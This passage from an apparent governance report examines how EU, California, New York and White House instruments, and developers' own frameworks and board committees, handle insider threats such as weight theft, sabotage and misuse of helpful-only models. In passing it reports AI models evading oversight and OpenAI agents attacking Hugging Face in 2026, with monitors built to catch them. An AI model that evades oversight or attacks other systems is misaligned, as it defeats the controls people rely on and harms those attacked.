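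### Whether EU law reaches internal use

All this matters less if the Act does not apply to a model until customers can use it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, and it is not clear that a model used only by employees has been placed on any market. The same question would arise today about the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before launching it, and about Anthropic's early in-house use of Claude Mythos Preview.

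Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models and systems that a company deploys internally, then tests them against the exemptions for research. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper are more doubtful in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They consider the scope of current rules ambiguous enough for internal systems to escape duties that lawmakers meant to impose.

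Several provisions favour the wider reading. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose internal model writes much of the code for its commercial chatbot may struggle to meet the first condition.

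However, Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, as well as models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Developers could describe nearly everything they do with an unreleased model as research. A court would probably have to decide whether an engineer who uses the model every day to build products is still doing research. Most of these engineers also work in the United States, which makes the rule on own use in the EU harder to apply.

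A company that has signed the Code must take account of the models it is developing or using in its safety framework, as well as those it sells. Its security duties cover a model's whole life, including development before release. However, the company can wait until the model goes on the market before giving the AI Office the Model Report, so a board committee that relied on the company's European filings could learn about an internal model several months after staff had started using it. Kwon and Casper criticise rules that assess a model at a single moment, because internal systems keep changing between assessments.

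### California and New York

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, explicitly addresses internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most demanding requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

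Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers events in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording covers an employee who steals the weights or secretly alters them, but not one who sabotages a safety test and leaves the weights untouched.

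The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from the internal use of models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. The statute names models that evade oversight as one source of this risk. A company could reasonably include employees' misuse of a helpful-only model, which is also internal use, but the statute does not require it to address such misuse separately.

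SB 53 contains very little about directors. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its plans, but the company chooses those practices. It could assign the work to a board committee or to a group of managers who never report to the board. The statute's whistleblower rules do require companies to give directors regular updates on concerns that employees raise.

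California's duty to report incidents is narrower than the European Code's. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copied the weights of an unreleased model and sold them to a foreign company, a signatory of the European Code would have five days to notify the AI Office. It might never have to send California an incident report about the same theft, unless a catastrophe followed. A board that wants to hear about stolen weights should therefore set its own reporting threshold rather than use the statute's.

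Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, fairly describes the law as a new baseline for transparency. Companies may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, so the public will not see many details of how they monitor their own staff.

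New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in 2026. Large developers will have to publish a framework much like the one California requires, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, each company decides what part its board will play.

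### The White House Accord

The most specific promise about boards in the United States is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. The companies' signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

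Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

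The accord is more concrete for directors than the European Code, because it specifies who reports to the committee and makes the committee responsible for fixing problems. It still leaves most of the design open. The companies promised to "designate" a committee, so they could give the work to an existing audit committee with a full agenda. The text does not define independence, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Executives signed the accord, but only their boards can make the arrangements it requires.

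The Accord largely omits insiders. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) together reproduce its opening, all four layers and its closing commitments, and none of these passages mentions employees, sabotage by staff or the theft of weights. The first layer's controls cover models' capabilities and alignment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and are also meant to stop models from hacking other systems.

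The word "like" allows a wider reading, and this kind of monitoring would catch some sabotage, since a tampered model may start to behave oddly. It would not catch theft, because copying a model does not change how it works. It would also miss an employee who uses a helpful-only model for harm if the controls checked only whether the model did what its users wanted. A company could therefore complete all four layers, and its board committee could receive every report the Accord calls for, without anyone asking how many staff can download the weights.

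An earlier White House pledge, by contrast, covered insider threats but gave boards no role. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights. Directors of a company that signed both pledges could sensibly have the new committee oversee those safeguards too.

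The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said it may make sense over time to turn its steps into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has similar provisions on risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. At the state level, Illinois requires audits, and California has passed laws on who may carry them out.

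The companies set deadlines when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should have announced a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

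If a company waits until each deadline, it will hire the auditor a month before the committee has to meet, so managers may choose the firm that checks their own controls and decide what it examines. The committee could still change the auditor's instructions, but only after the work had begun. That would also be a good time to add insider threats to the audit.

Crowell & Moring warn that the promise to meet regularly and agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Common standards for vetting staff or logging access to weights seem less likely to harm competition than an agreement on when to release models, but lawyers will probably want to attend both discussions.

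### Flexible duties and minimum standards

These instruments mostly let a company decide how to control insiders and then hold it to that decision, by law or by other means. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this approach in its assessment of the Accord. AI changes quickly, and a detailed rule could be out of date soon after lawmakers pass it. Companies that can choose their own auditors also avoid the delays of a government licensing system. If something goes wrong, the auditors' findings may help a court decide whether the company was reckless or unlucky.

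The institute, a libertarian think tank, also believes that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a developer that breaks a public pledge. This is plausible, but it depends on the agency's willingness to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump set up to coordinate federal AI policy with the industry and others. The agency could also enforce only what a developer had promised, and the published passages of the Accord do not mention insiders, so such enforcement would add little on insider threats.

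The main objection to requiring developers to follow their own plans is that it sets no minimum standard. The company in the earlier example, where 300 employees could copy the weights although its framework allowed only 40 to do so, has broken its framework and may face a penalty under SB 53. A rival that promised only to limit access "as appropriate" could let 300 people copy its weights and still have a good argument that it had complied.

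An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was stricter. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, a standard that courts could have applied regardless of what a company's own framework said. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Supporters of the present law can argue that published frameworks let customers, journalists and rivals compare companies, which puts some pressure on those with vague frameworks. This pressure is weakest for insider controls, because companies may redact details about them. The statute also penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework.

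The European Code comes closer to setting a minimum standard. A signatory's Security Goal must cover insiders, and the signatory must adopt the protections in Appendix 4.4 or explain to the AI Office what it has done instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere. Yet the word "appropriate" appears throughout the text, and the company itself proposes which risks are acceptable. Whether the Code works as a minimum will depend on how often the AI Office rejects those proposals, and the Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

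The argument for flexibility is much stronger for technical defences than for the work of a board. The best way to detect a hidden change in training code may well be different in two years. A rule that directors must learn at least once a year how many people can copy the weights, and who has checked that figure, would not go out of date in the same way. Neither state has such a rule, and the Code and the Accord authorise a committee to ask for this information but do not require it to.

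### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Role of the board | Insiders | Main duties | Enforcement and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A board committee or another independent body oversees systemic risk and receives assurance | Covers staff, senior management and AI models | Set a Security Goal that includes insiders; adopt listed protections or equivalents; report stolen weights within five days | Voluntary, but the Commission enforces the underlying Act, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
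| California's SB 53 | Company decides; directors appear only in the whistleblower rules | Covers theft or alteration of unreleased weights by "internal" parties | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company decides | Covers unreleased weights in terms close to California's | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
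| White House Accord | An independent board committee receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | No mention in the published passages, which concern model behaviour | Set up internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal force; possible action by the Federal Trade Commission over broken promises; first dates are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

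## Dividing responsibility among the board, executives and staff

American law mostly lets developers arrange their own oversight, so a board that wants someone to be accountable for insider risk has to assign that responsibility itself. Many banks and other large companies divide this kind of work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. Commitment 8 of the European Code divides responsibility in much the same way.

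In the three lines model, the people who do the work also run the controls on it. Separate specialists monitor those controls and challenge decisions they think are unsafe. Internal auditors, who do not answer to the managers they check, examine both groups and report to the board.

Research and infrastructure teams run most of the controls on insiders at a frontier AI developer. They decide which engineers need the model weights, review changes to training code, and remove permissions when people change jobs. Security and risk staff set limits on access, watch for unusual downloads, and question a research manager whose list of authorised people keeps growing. An internal auditor might pick 30 names from that list and ask whether each person still needs access, then copy a harmless test file to see whether security staff notice. The board oversees all three groups but does not do this work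 itself.

The people closest to a model often have reasons to relax the controls. A research manager with a release deadline will want the whole team to have access now, so someone whose bonus does not depend on that deadline needs the power to object. If the security and risk staff stop checking the controls, the board will probably learn of it only from an auditor.

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence model had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities had become blurred and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge front-line colleagues. An AI developer could easily repeat both mistakes. Its risk and audit staff may struggle to challenge its best researchers, who are hard to replace, and its security engineers may build and operate the same access system they are supposed to monitor. If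 they do, risk staff from outside the security department should test the system.

### Why insider risk needs one owner

The signs of a dishonest or disgruntled insider tend to reach different departments, and each sign may look harmless to the department that sees it. The personnel department may know that an engineer has missed a promotion or asked about outside work. Security staff hold the download logs. Lawyers know how much monitoring the employment contract and privacy law allow. Often only the research manager can tell whether the engineer's project explains a large download, or whether a training run is failing in a strange way.

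Google connected Linwei Ding's uploads, false building-entry records and undisclosed job in China only after he had resigned. At ByteDance, the intern's colleagues may have known about his quarrel over computing resources, while engineers reportedly saw only erratic training results.

An employee's misuse of a helpful-only model is especially easy to overlook because everyone who might catch it can reasonably believe it is someone else's responsibility. Security staff concentrate on stopping people from taking files, and this employee takes none. Another team looks for misuse, but only in customers' accounts. The research manager has already approved the employee's access and has no particular reason to read what the employee asks the model.

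One executive can close these gaps if the board gives them the authority to obtain information from all four departments and set common rules, and holds them responsible for the result. The chief security officer is usually the best choice, provided that the job covers misuse and sabotage as well as theft. A general counsel could also do it, but a lawyer worried about lawsuits may prefer to keep bad news out of the written reports that directors need. The European Code expects the executives who run research to take responsibility for the risks their work creates. One executive can still have overall responsibility, because the head of research can answer for who has access on the research teams while the chief security officer answers for the company's defences as a whole.

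When one person is responsible for managing insider risk, other managers may stop paying attention to it, and that person may be slow to report failures that reflect badly on them. The person responsible could also be the insider. The head of internal audit therefore needs to be able to contact directors without going through that person.

### Who decides, and who can refuse

Consider a developer whose chief security officer owns insider risk and whose chief risk officer runs neither research nor products. It could divide four common decisions like this:

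| Decision | Who decides | Who may veto | What goes to the board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access to weights | Head of infrastructure, at a research manager's request | Chief security officer | Every quarter, the number of people with access, the limit in the published framework, and any exceptions |
| Approving a helpful-only model | Head of research | Chief risk officer | Notice before anyone uses a version with dangerous capabilities; a quarterly list of versions and users |
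| Investigating a suspected employee | General counsel, after a referral from the chief security officer | No manager | Immediate notice if the case involves weights, a safety test or an executive; otherwise quarterly totals |
| Halting a training run | Any senior safety, security or research employee on duty; the chief executive decides whether to restart | Nobody may veto a halt; the chief risk officer may veto a restart | Notice within a day if staff suspect sabotage or a security breach; the reasons for restarting |

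The chief executive can overrule a veto, but only in writing, and the directors on the committee receive a copy the same day.

A board should not decide which individuals get access to model weights, because it cannot judge whether an engineer needs them. The head of infrastructure can judge this but will be under pressure to agree, so the chief security officer should be able to refuse. Permissions should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that somebody has to renew them. The engineer in Beijing who deleted 89 terabytes of data got in with an old password that still worked.

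Developers publish some of these controls without saying who operates them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets security requirements for models with High capability, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. It requires the company to limit access according to people's jobs, log it and review it regularly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on how the company meets new legal requirements, lists approval by more than one person among the controls on unreleased weights. Neither document identifies which manager approves a request or which can refuse it.

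**Helpful-only models.** The main danger with these models is what an authorised user could do with them, so the chief risk officer should hold the veto. The head of research should approve each version for a stated purpose, with a list of users and an end date. Safety researchers need these models, as Anthropic did for its virology trial, and a veto that takes three weeks to settle would delay their work or tempt them to bypass the veto. The chief risk officer should therefore have only a few days to object.

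**Investigations.** No manager should be able to stop an inquiry, because a manager may want to protect a valued engineer or may be involved. If Google's general counsel had been required to order a full search of Ding's past activity as soon as the company caught one upload, Google might have found the others while he still worked there.

The accused employee also needs protection, because an accusation can be mistaken or malicious. The ByteDance intern at first blamed a colleague. Security staff can suspend someone's access immediately without deciding whether they are guilty, and the personnel department can check that the inquiry is fair. If the suspect is an executive, the case should go directly to the chair of the board committee.

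Engineers can usually resume a halted training run from a saved copy, but they cannot recall stolen weights and may never find a hidden fault, so it makes sense to let fairly junior staff stop a run and to require a senior person to restart it. A halt still wastes time and expensive computing power, and a malicious employee could order one to cause disruption, so the company should record who ordered it and why.

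OpenAI adopted a procedure of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams if a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. The company expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. OpenAI designed the automated monitors to detect misbehaving models, so they may miss an engineer who secretly alters the training data.

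A company can also decide in advance when it will stop development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, meaning a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in hacking. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many other Astra tasks remained on hold, but OpenAI allowed work that met its new security requirements to continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

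The written rule still required someone to decide which work counted as further development and which safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's announcement did not identify that person or mention the board. In April 2025, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still promising a revision when it announced the pause.

### How developers' frameworks compare

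*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest standard, and gave more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "may consider". Governance counted for a quarter of the total score. One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more reviewed them all.

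Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but companies gave much less detail about who checks those decisions. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for a board risk committee, with 90% each. Eight companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

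OpenAI was among the seven. Its board committee can demand reports from managers, but the framework did not give the committee internal auditors to check whether those reports were accurate.

The results for seven leading developers were as follows.

| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Roles described in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
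| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | Safety Advisory Group advises; chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | Designated senior executives own risks; a Chief Responsible AI Officer has loosely defined duties |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | Chief Security Officer, a senior vice-president and lawyers receive reports on dangerous capabilities |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | Some mention of risk owners, with few details |
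| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | A leadership team, but no risk officer |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

None of the roles that Stelling and colleagues describe at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI is specifically responsible for insider threats. Microsoft's designated executives could cover them as part of a wider job. Amazon's Chief Security Officer is an obvious candidate, but that officer's stated role is to receive reports about what models can do, not what employees do with them. Amazon's nearly three pages on security measures earned the highest score for protecting models, at 74%. xAI, which wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", scored zero.

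These scores measure published promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Amazon and Meta are large listed companies with internal auditors, so a zero means only that their frameworks do not give those auditors a role in AI risk. By contrast, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The researchers say they could not judge whether a process worked well, and that others might score the same passage differently. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%.

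The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since older industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best governance commitment among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 75%, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. Copying board committees and audits should be easier than inventing new technical safeguards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since the scoring

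The scores for OpenAI and Anthropic are partly out of date. OpenAI has added a second framework, and Anthropic has replaced the policy that the researchers graded.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's basic decision process. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. That person also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Because the group cannot veto a release, the board is the only formal check on the chief executive, and it can intervene only if it learns of the decision.

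The Preparedness Framework says more about defences against insiders than about who is responsible for those defences. OpenAI requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, which would make sabotage harder. Management oversees the security programme. Reports on tests of the security controls go to the company's leaders, but the framework does not require anyone to send them to the board.

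The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, has an entry on insider threats that lists screening and training for staff and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and restrictions on what running models can send out. The section on responsibility for risk management names two companies but no individual. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited must comply with the European Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes, and would probably depend on their American colleagues to learn who can copy the weights.

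OpenAI allows several people to propose changes to this document, including the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and the Head of Preparedness. The legal department manages the process, and important changes go to the SSC and the Irish board. OpenAI does not say that the Chief Information Security Officer is responsible for insider threats, although that officer is the natural choice. The document covers internal use only in certain cases where a model might evade oversight, so it might not cover an employee who deliberately misuses a helpful-only model.

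OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The first review gives OpenAI a chance to consider which staff should have access. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear whether either body will see a particular decision.

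Reorganisations can also make a written allocation of responsibility unreliable. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A board that has assigned work to a team should expect to hear about changes to that team before they are reported in the press.

Anthropic earned the highest governance score partly because it had a dedicated executive for its safety policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and release decisions, oversaw how the company carried out the policy, and received anonymous reports of violations from staff. Complaints about the officer's conduct could go to the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the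 officer was mainly a decision-maker or an independent check on decisions, which matters because someone who approves a training run is badly placed to investigate a complaint about it.

Anthropic released version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, after the scoring had closed. This version describes its governance commitments as "similar to" the earlier ones, which suggests that the officer remains but does not establish what the job now includes. Version 3.2, issued on 29 April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it requires that the Trust receive regular briefings. These changes strengthen the checks from outside management but do not clarify who manages insider risk.

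*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, relays two criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin argues that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also says the separate compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right about the first point, whether Anthropic halts a dangerous training run depends more on who has the authority at the time than on a rule made in advance.

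Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to naming someone to handle insider threats, because the officer who oversees its whole policy should also answer for the security standards in it. But the ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, so even if the officer made sure Anthropic fully met it, the company might still have nobody responsible for stopping an employee who works with a foreign intelligence service.

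## Independent board committees and trusts

It is unclear which executive is responsible for insider risk at either OpenAI or Anthropic, so someone outside management has to notice the gap and insist that the company close it. Boards usually give this kind of work to a committee of independent directors, who are not executives and have no ties to the company that could bias their judgement. Independence matters especially for insider risk because the executives and senior researchers who brief the board often have the widest access, and one of them could be the insider.

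### What makes a committee independent

The simplest requirement is that no executive sits on the committee. Staff are less likely to criticise a chief executive who is in the room, and directors cannot confidentially plan an inquiry into someone who receives the committee's papers.

Commercial ties are harder to judge. Under Nasdaq's rules for listed companies, a director who runs one of the company's customers fails the independence test only if the customer pays more than $200,000 a year or 5% of the company's revenue, whichever is higher. At a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the customer could pay nearly $1 billion a year and the director would still pass, even if the customer relied on the developer for low prices or early access to models. A board could set a stricter rule for its safety committee and exclude anyone who runs a large customer or supplier. If it also excluded everyone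 who had ever worked at a developer, it would struggle to find directors who understand how a training run can go wrong.

Committee members usually have other jobs, so they need staff of their own. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives the audit committee of a listed American company the authority to hire lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee has no such right unless the board grants it. Even two or three specialists whom only the committee could hire or dismiss would help, because they could spend a week examining download logs that directors would otherwise see only as a chart. The committee also needs a lawyer who does not advise the chief executive, because a general counsel works with the executives every day and would be badly placed to help directors investigate one.

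Members should also be able to question employees without their managers present and to read the original records. With that access, SolarWinds' directors might have learned of the specialist's complaint about weak security.

### Fixes, delays and halts

A committee that can only ask questions depends on managers to act on the answers. Committees should also be able to order a fix by a set deadline, with a named executive responsible, and to stop the work in question if the deadline is missed.

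Developers that give a committee power to intervene usually mention the power to delay a release. Delaying a release does little against insiders, who can misuse, damage or copy a model months before customers see it. A committee with no other power might learn that nobody was monitoring employees' use of a helpful-only model and be unable to stop that use. The committee therefore also needs authority to suspend a training run, restrict internal use or reduce the number of people with access.

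Directors should seldom have to use these powers. A committee that meets every month or two cannot respond to a theft in progress, so staff on duty have to halt the work first. The committee becomes important when the chief executive wants to restart the work and the chief risk officer objects, or when managers have repeatedly promised to shorten an access list that has been too long for three consecutive quarters.

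The committee also needs protection from the full board. If a simple majority of the board can replace the committee's members, those who block a profitable release may soon lose their seats. A company could let only independent directors remove members, or promise to tell a regulator before it reduces the committee's powers.

### Writing insiders into the charter

A board sets out a committee's duties and powers in a charter. Managers who dislike a committee's questions may read a phrase such as "safety and security" narrowly, even though it sounds broad enough to include insiders. More specific wording would leave less room for argument.

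| Subject | Wording that could leave insiders out | Wording that covers them |
|---|---|---|
| People | Malicious users and outside attackers | Employees, contractors, executives and AI agents with access to company systems |
| Models | Models proposed for release | Every model from the start of training until the company deletes the weights, including helpful-only and retired versions |
| Conduct | Unauthorised access | Theft, harmful use of authorised access, and tampering with training, tests or safeguards |
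| Information | Reports from management | Original logs, private meetings with staff, and direct contact with internal audit |
| Power | Delay a release | Delay a release, suspend a training run or internal use, and withdraw access |

The charter should also send any report of suspicion about an executive straight to the committee's chair, because it might otherwise have to pass through that executive's office.

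### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more extensive published powers than any comparable body at an American developer, but it started out much weaker. OpenAI's board created it on 28 May 2024, six months after the failed dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led the committee: Altman, Bret Taylor (its chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five heads of technical departments also joined, so six of the nine founding members, counting Altman, worked for the company. One was the head of security, who would have helped to review safeguards he was responsible for. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

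OpenAI rebuilt the committee when that review ended (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency. Altman was no longer a member, and Engadget interpreted his removal as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest (*OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*).

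The new committee could, with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI addressed safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on safety tests for major models, and the safety and security teams would report to it regularly. After the 90-day review, OpenAI also said it was dividing up internal information more strictly and hiring more people for round-the-clock security. Both measures can help against insiders, the first by limiting which files each employee can open and copy. OpenAI did not say how many employees lost access.

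### The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's powers became firmer when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit had always controlled OpenAI's business, and OpenAI at first wanted to end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have objected. After a year of review, they accepted a different plan, under which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and can appoint and remove its directors.

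OpenAI made its promises in a 27 October memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in a parallel set of commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The most unusual promise is that, on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance with other interests.

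Suppose the head of security wants to cut the number of employees who can copy the weights from 300 to 40, which would delay a product by a month. The rule would bar the directors from refusing because of lost sales, but they could still refuse because they thought the delay would hold back research that benefits people or help a less careful competitor. Directors who believe that OpenAI's success is good for humanity can recast many commercial arguments as arguments about the mission, so the rule restricts the reasons they can act on more than the decisions they can make.

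The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, with authority over safety and security practices in model development and deployment across OpenAI. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group was to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which gives the SSC some protection that most board committees lack.

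This wording probably covers an employee who steals or sabotages a model in training. It is less clear what the SSC could do about internal misuse, because it has explicit power to halt only releases. To stop employees from using an unreleased model, it would have to rely on its more general powers to require fixes and approve the company's actions. OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution of September 2024 that defines the SSC's authority.

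The chair's right to information is also limited. Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever that board receives on safety and security. If managers keep a suspected theft from the company's directors, this clause gives him no right to be told. The SSC's general authority to review security practices might let it demand the records anyway, but the memorandum does not set out how.

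The same memorandum requires OpenAI Group to have an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors only. Theft of model weights would concern both committees, the SSC as a security failure and the Audit and Risk Committee as a serious corporate loss, so each could assume the other was monitoring who has access to the weights. The two boards should agree in writing which committee oversees insider risk. The SSC is the better choice because it can halt a release and its chair does not sit on the company's board.

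In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the reorganisation, said the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan. The coalition most valued the duty to consider only the mission.

### Two delays and a second director

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

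Kolter's testimony was under oath, so it carries more weight than a company announcement. It shows that the committee can slow a release, although the quoted remarks do not identify the models, dates or reasons. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive. The testimony was about releases and does not show that the SSC has ever restricted employees' access to an internal model.

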